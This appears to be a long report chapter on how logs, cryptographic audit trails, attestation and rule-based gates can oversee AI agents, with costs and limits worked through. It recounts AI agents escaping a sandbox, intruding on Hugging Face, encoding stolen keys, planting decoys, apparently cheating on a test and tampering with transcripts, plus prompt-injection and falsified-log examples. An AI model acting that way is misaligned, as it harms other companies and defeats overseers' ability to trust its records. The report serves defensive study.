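An investigator can use the log to work backwards from a disputed cancellation. Suppose a customer complains that a shop's AI agent cancelled her coat order without her agreement. The log shows that she agreed to cancel her headphones, and that two seconds later the agent cancelled the coat because it put the wrong order number in the tool call. The rule that requires a customer's agreement let the call through because it checked that she had agreed to a cancellation but didn't compare the order numbers. The shop can correct the rule and search the log for other cancellations where the two numbers differ.

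Without the arguments, the log would show only an agreement followed by a cancellation, and the shop would probably blame the customer. Without the results, nobody could tell whether she had clicked "yes" or "no". Without the session number, the agreement could have come from any customer talking to an agent at 14:03. The policy decision shows whether a rule gave the wrong answer or never ran, since the two faults need different repairs. The version numbers narrow the search for other affected customers. If the faulty rule went live on Monday, last month's cancellations are probably fine.

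The times in a log can be unreliable because several computers usually contribute to it, and their clocks may disagree. If the order database's clock is five seconds slow, the log puts the cancellation before the agreement, and the agent seems to have acted without asking. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach recommends recording model actions, tool calls, identity events and network events on one clock.

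Even a complete log of this kind doesn't show why the model chose the wrong number. It may also leave out what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the usual log fields are not enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI systems, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what. If an employee had approved the cancellation, for example, the log might record her name and the time, but not whether her screen displayed the order number or whether she thought the agent was supposed to check it.

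### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
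|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed | Build in logging that helps people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system after its release |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period |

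Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. The provider must also give the authorities access to the logs it controls if they make a reasoned request.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that the Act gives no such list for other systems, and that providers should choose what to record based on the risk assessment and the system's purpose. A provider that doesn't foresee a wrong argument in a tool call might therefore not record arguments. Rules written in advance have the same problem, but it's easier to solve for logs, because recording an extra field rarely interferes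 with the agent.

Because a company has to keep only the logs "under its control", the record can also be split between companies. A bank that uses another company's model may have the tool calls, while the model's provider has the record of which version was running. Six months can be too short as well. A rejected job applicant who learns after eight months that a system screened her out may find that the log no longer exists.

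These duties haven't taken effect yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, delays of 16 and 12 months according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) says the duties were delayed so that the necessary standards and support measures would be in place first.

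Many of the agents discussed so far would be exempt even then. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what it is for, so a very capable coding agent isn't automatically included. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market. Article 12 probably wouldn't have applied to the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Producing one case on demand

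A company can keep logs for years and still be unable to explain a particular decision. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* gives the example of a firm whose AI tool sorts customer complaints. A reviewer asks why the tool gave one safety complaint a low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no record that connects the complaint, the tool's output, any human review and the final decision.

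The article proposes regular "proof drills" to find such gaps early. A team picks one recent case in which an AI system changed a consequential step and has a limited time to assemble a file that an outsider can follow. Seventy-two hours is the suggested starting point, with more or less time depending on the risk. The file needs four things:

- the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times
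- the model version, instructions and settings in force at the time, with the approval of any major changes
- the information that shaped the outcome and where it came from
- the person responsible, the checks that took place, and the reasons for any later changes

The shop's log would supply most of the first item. For the second, somebody would have to find the agent's instructions and identify who approved the faulty rule. A failed drill identifies a weakness that the organisation should fix and retest, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing, according to The Regulatory Review.

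Drills are cheap, and they test something that a written policy can't guarantee. But one case is a small sample. If an organisation can't reconstruct 5% of its cases and runs a drill on a random case every month, the chance that at least one drill in a year fails is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The chance is lower if the organisation chooses the cases itself and avoids awkward ones, so an outside reviewer should choose them. A drill also starts from a case somebody has already selected, so it doesn't help anyone find the one harmful action among thousands of ordinary ones.

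### How Hugging Face rebuilt the July intrusion

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how the company's staff reconstructed a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. They recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Schneier (2026) quotes the summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

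Most of this material came from the agent's own logs. During the response, Hugging Face retrieved some of them from an outside machine the agent had been using. The investigators then matched the agent's commands with Hugging Face's own platform records, which gave them two accounts of many of the same events.

Hugging Face was lucky to recover any of the agent's logs. The recovered activity lasted about four and a half days, but Dubach points out that only about two and a half of those were inside Hugging Face's systems, so the company's own records couldn't have covered the rest. Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agent's logs, so the agent may have taken more than the 17,600 actions recovered.

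The agent's logs came from a machine that the agent controlled, so it could have altered them. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, METR found that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Matching the logs with the platform's records offers some protection, but only for actions that left a trace in both.

### Seven weeks of reading

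Reading 17,600 actions at one minute each takes

17,600 ÷ 60 ≈ 293 hours

or more than seven working weeks for one person. Ten people could finish in about four days, if they didn't need to compare notes. Grouping helps, since reading one cluster a minute would take only about 105 hours, but a minute is very little time for several related commands. Someone trying to keep up with the intrusion as it happened would have had an even harder job. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a count of 7,677 actions for 11 July alone, or 128 hours of reading in a single day.

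Most of the actions failed, and a reader had to check thousands of failures to find the ones that succeeded. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face calling reconstruction by hand "impractical".

Hugging Face used language model agents to investigate an intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents built a timeline, listed the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the days the company would normally have expected.

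Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the investigators first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The models' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

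### Finding what matters

Conventional software had recorded much of the intrusion, but recording an event is much easier than recognising that it matters. Recognising that requires either a known pattern to match the event against, or a person or model to assess it.

Hugging Face needed a complete list of the stolen passwords and keys so that it could replace them. According to noze, a simple pattern search of the logs found only about a quarter, because the agent had encoded the rest. The investigators worked out the encoding with help from the model GLM-5.2 and then recovered about four times as many, as ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) also reports. Once they knew the encoding, an ordinary program could decode any number of further entries.

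Decoding the passwords was a good use of a model that nobody fully trusts, because a wrong guess about the encoding would have produced gibberish and been easy to spot. The model's judgement that an action was a decoy is harder to check, because a mistaken explanation may sound as plausible as a correct one. People can reasonably accept the decoded passwords after a quick look, but they should reread at least a sample of the actions that a model has dismissed as decoys.

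Other patterns can be detected without a model. Dubach notes that Hugging Face's access controls refused 84 operations on stores of passwords and keys. A program can count refusals and raise an alert at the tenth. An administrator's badly configured script would also trigger the alert, but that false positive would be worth having. A count of refusals doesn't include successful reads, however, and the controls allowed the agents to read one item that contained 136 keys.

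During the intrusion, conventional tools collected signals from Hugging Face's systems, and a language model sorted them. Published accounts differ on what went wrong. noze reports that nobody put the signals together in time. ZenML reports that the system did connect them but rated them as less serious than they were and didn't alert the staff on call. ZenML's account fits better with Hugging Face's statement that connecting the signals exposed the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

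### What the records left open

Even after all this work, the logs didn't show some important facts, including whose agent was responsible. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on the day Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked it whether OpenAI was affected. OpenAI took another four days to connect the intrusion to its own agents.

Neither company's part of the record was enough to identify the agent's operator. Dubach argues that every party should keep logs that let the others reconstruct events. A shared run number on outgoing requests would help trace legitimate traffic, but an agent that has escaped its sandbox can leave it out.

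The records were also ambiguous about what the agent had taken. Hugging Face first wrote that the agent had accessed benchmark solutions in five customer datasets. It later revised this to say that the names and files of the five datasets suggested a connection to the benchmark. An access log can show that someone opened a file called "solutions", but a person has to examine the file to know whether it contains solutions.

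According to noze, network records rule out a bulk extraction of the company's internal database. This is reasonable because copying a large database produces a lot of traffic. But as Dubach warns, some data may still have left. A stolen key, for example, is only a few dozen characters long, so sending it out would produce little traffic.

Logs don't record an agent's purpose, so any account of its motive is an interpretation. Hugging Face plausibly inferred from the pattern of actions that the agent wanted to cheat on its test.

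### Storage and privacy

Text is cheap to store. If each log entry takes a kilobyte, 17,600 actions fill about 18 megabytes, and a billion agent decisions, roughly a month's worth at Anthropic, fill one terabyte. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping six months of such entries costs about $120 a month. Keeping everything the model read before each decision, at 400 kilobytes per entry, raises the bill to about $48,000 a month, though much of that text repeats from one step to the next and could be stored once. Either sum is small for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents.

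Privacy is a more serious problem, because a log detailed enough for an investigator is also valuable to a thief. The shop's log reveals what its customers buy, and a complete trace of an agent that signs in to a bank may contain the password.

Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that researchers led by HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets between July and November 2026 and watched for anyone who used them. Data from at least three providers leaked. Thieves tested some of the fake keys within hours, then used them for tens of thousands of requests. In other cases, companies that resell access to models could read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging features. The study didn't measure how well companies protect their own agents' logs, but those logs contain the same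 kind of text.

A company can reduce the danger by removing secrets before it writes an entry. That again depends on known patterns, and a filter that recognises ordinary passwords would miss encoded ones, as the first search at Hugging Face did. Removing too much also destroys evidence. If the shop blanked out order numbers, nobody could discover that the agent had cancelled the wrong order. For many fields, it is better to replace each value with a code that is always the same for that value. An investigator can then see that two entries involve the same key or customer without learning which. The Regulatory Review likewise accepts redaction in a proof drill if a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence.

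Using a hosted model to read the logs creates another risk, because the firm that hosts it receives a copy of everything in them. Hugging Face avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so the stolen credentials in the logs were not sent to another firm. Smaller companies may not have the hardware to do the same.

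## Cryptographic audit trails

Some of the logs that Hugging Face studied came from a machine the agent controlled, so the agent could have edited them. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent edits, but anyone who checks it can detect them mathematically. The check requires no rule about what is harmful and no judgement about the entries. It doesn't establish that the entries are true, because a false entry passes if nobody has edited it.

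### Hash chains

A hash function turns any data into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or a year of logs. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Two inputs can in principle share a hash, but nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256, and finding one by trial would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A hash can therefore be used to identify the data it was computed from.

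Storing a separate hash beside each entry wouldn't protect a log, because someone who changes an entry can replace its hash too. A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before. If eₙ is the nth entry and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

where H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value.

The shop's log records that the agent cancelled order 5512, the coat, instead of order 5521. Suppose someone later changes the number in the log to hide the mistake. The hashes in this example are made up and only four characters long.

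| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer agrees to cancel order 5521 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent cancels order 5512 | a94b | 03d8 |
| 3 | Agent emails a receipt | 52f0 | e6b7 |

The checking program confirms entry 1. It then hashes 7c1e together with the edited text of entry 2 and gets 03d8, but the log contains a94b, so the check fails. If the editor replaces a94b with 03d8, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because the recorder computed 52f0 from a94b. But if the editor also replaces 52f0 with e6b7, the whole chain passes.

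The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody else has a copy of the latest hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a log of this kind for agents, warns that only such a copy can expose a privileged user who rewrites the entire log. The copy also exposes the removal of the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. A hash is 32 bytes, so a company can easily send it to a timestamping service or publish it on a blockchain.

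The recorder can also sign each entry with a secret key, so nobody without the key can forge a chain. An intruder who takes over the recorder may also get the key. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits Schneier and Kelsey with a method that protects entries made before the break-in. The recorder regularly derives a new key and destroys the old one, so the intruder never gets the keys for earlier entries.

The log in *aiAuthZ* chains hashes of sensitive content and stores the content itself separately, so the company can erase personal data and still verify the chain.

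### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward for an outsider who wants to check one entry, because connecting it to the latest hash takes all the entries in between. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The recorder hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of four entries, then

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

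To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the operator supplies d and H(a ‖ b). The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a ‖ b), and compares the outcome with the root. This inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so the proof for a tree with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

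The proof contains no other entries, so the shop could prove to one customer that her cancellation is in the log without showing her anyone else's. A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with new ones only at the end.

### Certificate Transparency

Merkle trees already protect the system of website certificates, which most people use every day. A browser recognises a bank's website by its certificate, a signed statement that a certain cryptographic key belongs to the site. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created false ones for Google and other sites. At the time, website owners had no reliable way to find out which certificates existed in their names.

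Certificate Transparency records certificates in logs that anyone can search. According to *Right to History* (2026), it now protects billions of certificates. The logs accept false certificates as well as real ones, so website owners have to check the logs for certificates they didn't request.

The system works well partly because major browsers reject a certificate without signed promises from log operators to include it, so an attacker gains little by keeping a false certificate out of the logs. Agents' logs usually lack this protection, since a payment goes through whether or not it is recorded. A payment service could add it by refusing any request from an agent that lacks a signed receipt from the log.

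A dishonest log operator could still show different logs to different people. It might show a bank's customer a tree that contains a false certificate for the bank, and show the bank a tree without it. Each tree is valid and grows correctly, so its inclusion and consistency proofs pass. The customer and the bank could discover the deception by comparing roots, but they have no particular reason to contact each other.

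Independent witnesses can make the comparison for them. A witness signs a new root only if the tree extends the last one it signed. Suppose users accept a root only if three of the same five witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of three share at least one witness, and if that witness is honest, it won't sign both versions.

A company that keeps logs of its own agents could deceive a regulator in the same way. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that an append-only log controlled by the operator still requires others to trust the operator. The witnesses therefore have to be outside the company.

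### AEGIS: a gate with a tamper-evident log

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) presents a system that combines rules for tool calls with a tamper-evident log. In one example, an agent is supposed to summarise customer feedback, but a hidden instruction makes it send the database a command that deletes the table `audit_log`. A rule can stop the command before it runs, whereas a hash chain might reveal the deletion afterwards but couldn't restore the entries.

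AEGIS adds code to the software library the agent uses to receive the model's replies. When a reply contains a tool call, this code pauses the agent and sends the call to a separate program, the gateway. The gateway collects all the text in the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, and compares it with 22 patterns for known kinds of attack and data leak. It also applies the company's own rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. AEGIS signs a record of each decision and adds it to a SHA-256 hash chain.

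| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 attacks | All blocked |
| 500 harmless tool calls | 6 flagged (1.2%) |
| 1,000 tool calls on a local installation | Median delay of 8.3 milliseconds |

The delay is negligible compared with the second or more that a language model usually takes to respond. All six false positives were ordinary database queries with "or" in their conditions, which resemble a common attack. At the same rate, agents that make 10,000 harmless calls a day would trigger 120 false positives.

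The attack result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yuan and colleagues chose the 48 attacks from documented techniques, many of which the gateway's patterns also describe. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, catching all 48 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. The researchers acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. It also doesn't cover calls that bypass the modified library, so a script the agent writes could contact a service without the gateway receiving the request.

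These tests measured the gate, not the audit trail. The hash function and signatures protect the trail against later edits, and that protection doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers chose. But a call that never reaches the gateway also leaves no entry in the trail.

### Signed statements from secure hardware

A log entry that names the model is only as reliable as the program that wrote it. A provider could record the name of an expensive model while running a cheaper one, or replace the model that a regulator tested with a different one. Secure hardware can provide better evidence of which model ran.

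Attestation lets a customer check which program a provider is running. A secure processor contains a secret key, and its manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. When the protected program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash. The customer compares this hash with that of the program the provider promised to run. If the program also hashes the model's weights as it loads them, the processor's signature can cover the model too. The program can then sign each answer with a key that stays in protected memory.

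Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe attestation as fast, but it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the implementation. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to side-channel leaks among the things that must be sound. Song adds that the method depends on particular graphics processors and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Physical attacks are also a concern, because the operator whose honesty is in question often has the machine in its own building.

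All of this becomes part of the trusted base, making it much larger and harder to verify than the monitor Anderson described. Attestation also identifies a program without showing that it works correctly. It is still useful for audit trails, because a company can run the recorder on secure hardware and show outsiders that nobody has replaced it with another version.

### Proofs that a model produced an output

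A cryptographic proof can do the same job without trust in a chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as the root of a Merkle tree, and for each answer it supplies a proof that

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the answer, F is the computation, W is the committed weights, x is the prompt, and r is the seed for any random choices. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of this statement.

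Repeating the whole computation would require the weights, so these proofs use shortcuts. Most of a language model's computation is adding up products. A technique called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the prover must give an answer consistent with the previous one. A prover who starts from a false sum will almost certainly fail. In practice, a hash function usually generates the random numbers, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone.

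Producing the proofs takes far more computing than the original computation, but this overhead has fallen quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports results for Solberg's own system and compares it with zkLLM (2024) and Anthropic's FlashProve (2026). The figures for Attestable, a startup, come from a company blog post that Xia and colleagues cite.

| System | Largest model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
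| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 223 seconds for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens |

Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but the systems used different processors and prove different claims. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the answer. Sable's proof covers every generated token, but it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Attestable's results are preliminary, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

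A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and takes about 50 times as long as generating the answer. Anthropic's agents make about a billion decisions a month, and proving that many at this length would cost $64 million. Anthropic's models are also probably much larger than the one these figures are based on.

Sable also makes the model less accurate. It requires every step to be exact, but ordinary language models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of operations. Sable therefore runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version picks the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of cases and scores slightly lower on a general knowledge test (81.8%, down from 83.2%). A company has to serve the converted model for the proof to apply to what its customers receive.

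Spot checks take much less computation than proving every answer. A provider can commit to all its answers before it learns which ones it must prove. If it used a cheaper model for 5% of them, 100 random checks would have about a 99.4% chance of detecting it, by the same calculation as for proof drills.

A verifier can also check random parts of a single computation. In a test with Llama-2-7B, the method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) committed to the record of a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the whole computation. But checking random parts gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof. At the default settings of Song's sampling system, a provider could skip almost half of the computation every time and still pass.

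Random checks are good at exposing a provider that routinely cheats, but they would probably miss a single harmful action among a million. Even a complete proof only establishes where an answer came from, so it would still be valid if the approved model wrote a command that deleted a customer's files.

### An unchanged entry can be false

A hash chain has a similar limit, because it can show that an entry hasn't changed but not that it was ever true. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) demonstrated this with aider, a coding harness. A harness is the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, and it usually writes the log as well. The researchers gave aider a hash chain and made it falsify its own log. In 14 runs it added a sentence the model had never produced, and in another 14 it left out a reply. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

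Logs can also have gaps when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding harness, rejects some replies that contain several tool calls and asks the model to try again, but its log includes neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs had gaps of this kind, and nothing in those logs showed that anything was missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another tamper-evident log for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

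*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that stronger cryptography can't reveal an action that was never logged. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every external email its agent sent, and the agent's log contains only approved emails. If the agent had also sent an unapproved email and left it out, the log would be identical, including its hashes and signatures, so no method that reads only the log can distinguish the two cases. Zhao also worked on AEGIS, and so is an unlikely critic of signed logs.

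A single confirmed email sent without approval is enough to refute the company's claim, as long as the record of approvals is complete.

An intact log also doesn't establish whether an action was acceptable. The entry for the wrongly cancelled coat would pass every check. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm an email, but the company's policy requires approval from a separate authorisation server, which has no record of it. The email broke the policy even if the log entry is accurate. An auditor would need the policy and the server's records as well as the agent's log to discover this.

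### A recorder outside the agent's reach

Putting the recorder where the agent can't control it solves part of this problem. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that checks and records tool calls on a separate machine and keeps the keys and policy off the agent's own machine. An agent that takes over its own machine therefore can't edit the log or sign false entries.

A second record can also expose omissions. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's signed log shows three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which handles every outgoing email, shows four. The comparison reveals the missing entry but not whether the agent sent the fourth email, because a person might have used the same account.

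Such second records seem to be rare. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework. Two language models made this assessment from the source code, and people didn't check that part of it.

The researchers built a second recorder outside the harness. It logs the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that start, and the files that change. An ordinary program of about 230 lines, plus a short set of rules for each log format, compares this record with the harness's own log. The program found all 28 falsehoods in aider's log. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

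Language models that had only the harness's log did much worse than the program, which had a second record to compare it with. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of unaltered ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% and 42%. This suggests that a company should add an independent recorder before paying for a better log reader, but it doesn't show that conventional software reads logs better than a model does, because the program had more information.

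The recorder has to record at the right points. In 11 runs, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before passing it to the model, so the record of model traffic contained the same false result as the log. The second recorder had also saved the failed test's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, which exposed the change every time. But an exit code wouldn't expose a harness that altered the details of a test's output without changing the pass or fail result.

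The operator must also be prevented from rewriting the second record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched. That check works for a company that rents its model from another firm. When OpenAI runs its own models as agents, it is both the operator and the provider, so an independent copy would have to come from someone else.

A recorder also misses whatever doesn't pass through it. An agent that escapes its sandbox through an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's agents did in July, can act on other companies' systems without adding anything to its operator's record. The evidence is then in those companies' logs, if they keep any.

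## How much of the oversight work conventional software can carry

Each of the eight tools, like an independent recorder, can observe only part of what an agent does and depends on something people have to supply.

| Tool | What it observes | What it decides without judgement | What people must supply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec's rules | A proposed tool call and the run so far | Whether the call matches a rule | Triggers and predicates | The agent causes the same harm through an action that no rule covers |
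| Company policy as code | A tool call and the company's database | Whether dates, amounts and earlier steps meet the policy | A precise policy, and a choice between readings of unclear sentences | A rule misstates the policy, or a clause has no rule |
| CaMeL | Where each value came from and who may read it | Whether a tool may receive that value | Labels and a policy for each tool | The harmful request or plan comes from a trusted source |
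| Static analysis | The text of a program | Whether the code matches a known kind of flaw | Lists of untrusted sources and dangerous uses | The code does the wrong thing without any known flaw |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and its proof | Whether every step follows | The specification | The proof is valid but the statement is wrong |
| Sandbox | Attempts to reach files, programs and networks | Whether the agent may reach them | A list of what the task needs | A permitted service or the sandbox itself has a flaw |
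| Activity log | The events its designers chose to record | Nothing, until someone searches it | The choice of fields, and readers | Nobody notices the entry that matters |
| Cryptographic audit trail | Hashes and signatures of log entries | Whether an entry has changed | An independent recorder and an outside copy of the latest hash | A false entry passes, and a missing one leaves no sign |

The tools also work at different times, so one can't simply replace another. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that a check before the run can inspect an agent's code but not its actual behaviour. A check during the run can block actions, but only those within its reach. Afterwards, investigators can combine records from several systems, but they can't recover information that was never recorded.

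A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a policy requires a user's approval before each payment but the log has no field for approvals, software cannot determine from the log whether the AI system complied, no matter how many payments are recorded.

### Where the tools do well

Conventional software can oversee an AI system well when people can name the bad event in advance and the event has to pass a checkpoint where a program can recognise it. For example, a program can catch a refund made after the 30-day deadline just by counting days.

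For rules this clear, conventional software can do better than an AI-based monitor. Yu and colleagues compared their drafted airline rules with a language model that read the conversation and checked each change. The agent solved 32% of the tasks in all five attempts with the rules, but only 16% with the monitoring model. A company could run that model on its own computers, and a larger one might have done better. Drafting a set of rules with a large hosted model cost only $1.02, and applying them required no model.

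How much a rule helps depends on how often it applies. Reddy and colleagues express this as

overall gain ≈ share of tasks where a gate fires × gain on those tasks

In their first airline test, the tasks where a gate fired account for about 10 of the 12.4 points gained overall.

### Meaning, intent and many small steps

The tools do badly when the harm depends on a text's meaning. In *Governed MCP* (2026), a simple pattern filter on its own caught about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts. AEGIS blocked every attack in its own test, but its patterns already described many of those attacks. People can word the same harmful request in many ways, so a filter's score depends heavily on who chose the test examples.

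Conventional software has difficulty identifying intent because an agent that deletes old backups to save money makes the same tool call as one that deletes them to hide evidence. Earlier events in the trace may suggest which intent the agent had, but someone would have to specify what the program should look for.

Harm can also build up from steps that are harmless individually. Suppose a shop requires approval for any refund above $50, and an agent makes 200 refunds of $49 to the same person. Each refund goes through without approval, and the shop loses $9,800. A limit on the daily total would stop this, but someone has to anticipate the problem and set the limit. If several agents issue the refunds, the limit has to apply to their combined total.

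*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tested several defences on records of four attacks. A network filter, a file monitor and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four. Software that analysed each agent separately caught none, because each agent's behaviour looked plausible. A system that combined several kinds of check and compared the agents with one another caught all four and took less than a tenth of a millisecond per record.

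So conventional software can detect some combined harms, but the test covered only four attacks, and the system's designers ran it themselves. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents another system, with 170 rules for single actions and seven for multi-step attacks. Its designers couldn't measure how much the seven rules helped, because the available benchmarks score each action separately.

When no rule fits, someone has to read the records, and AI models can't yet reliably replace people in that work. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the outside investigators of OpenAI's July incident used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to help examine 1.2 million stored entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were too confident in their conclusions.

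### What false alarms cost

Even a low false positive rate can create a lot of work, because harmful actions are rare. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and its rules flag 1.2% of harmless actions, as AEGIS did, the rules will raise about 12,000 false alarms a day.

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.012 ≈ 12,000 a day

review time = 12,000 × 2 minutes = 400 hours a day

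Reviewing the alerts takes 400 hours a day, which is full-time work for 50 people. Even if the rules catch all ten harmful actions, only about one alert in 1,200 is for a harmful action. If the rules catch 26%, the share that the filter in *Governed MCP* caught, reviewers will find two or three of the ten.

The 1.2% rate is based on only six errors in 500 calls, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.6%. At those rates, the daily review would take about 150 to 870 hours.

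The speed of review matters as well as its cost, because AEGIS pauses the agent for up to five minutes while a person decides. If the alerts arrived evenly through the day, the company would need about 17 reviewers on duty at all times to keep up.

| Arrangement | Harmless actions flagged each day | Human review each day |
|---|---|---|
| Review every alert | 12,000 | 400 hours |
| Block every flagged action without review | 12,000 | None |
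| Narrower rules that flag 0.1% | 1,000 | 33 hours |
| Narrower rules that flag 0.01% | 100 | 3 hours |
| A model dismisses 95% of the false alarms | 12,000, of which 600 reach a person | 20 hours |

Blocking without review moves the cost from reviewers to the agents' users. If a task takes 50 actions and the errors are spread at random, the chance that at least one harmless action gets blocked is

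1 − 0.988⁵⁰ ≈ 45%

Real errors tend to cluster, so some agents would be blocked constantly and others never. This may be tolerable if the agent can find a permitted route, as the agents in the MALADE test did, but it is much worse if the blocked action is an urgent payment. The company should still review a sample of blocked actions. Reading 30 a day takes an hour and would quickly reveal a rule that is wrong in the same way every time.

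Narrower rules can remove most of the errors with little downside if the errors have a common cause, as AEGIS's did. Yuan and colleagues suggest relaxing the pattern that flagged ordinary database queries for particular tools only. An attack that matches that pattern on one of those tools might then get through.

A company would also have trouble proving that its corrected rules were good enough. If they raised no false alarms on the same 500 calls, their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 200 hours of review a day. To be 95% confident that review would take no more than an hour a day, the company would have to test the rules on about 100,000 harmless calls and get no false alarms.

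A common compromise is to have conventional software check everything and a model examine only what the software flags. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes such a system. It makes a plan at the start of each task, conventional software compares every tool call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines the mismatches. In the example, the model would read about 12,000 actions a day instead of a million. But if it wrongly dismissed one harmful action in ten, one a day would get through, and harmful actions that the software didn't flag would never reach the model.

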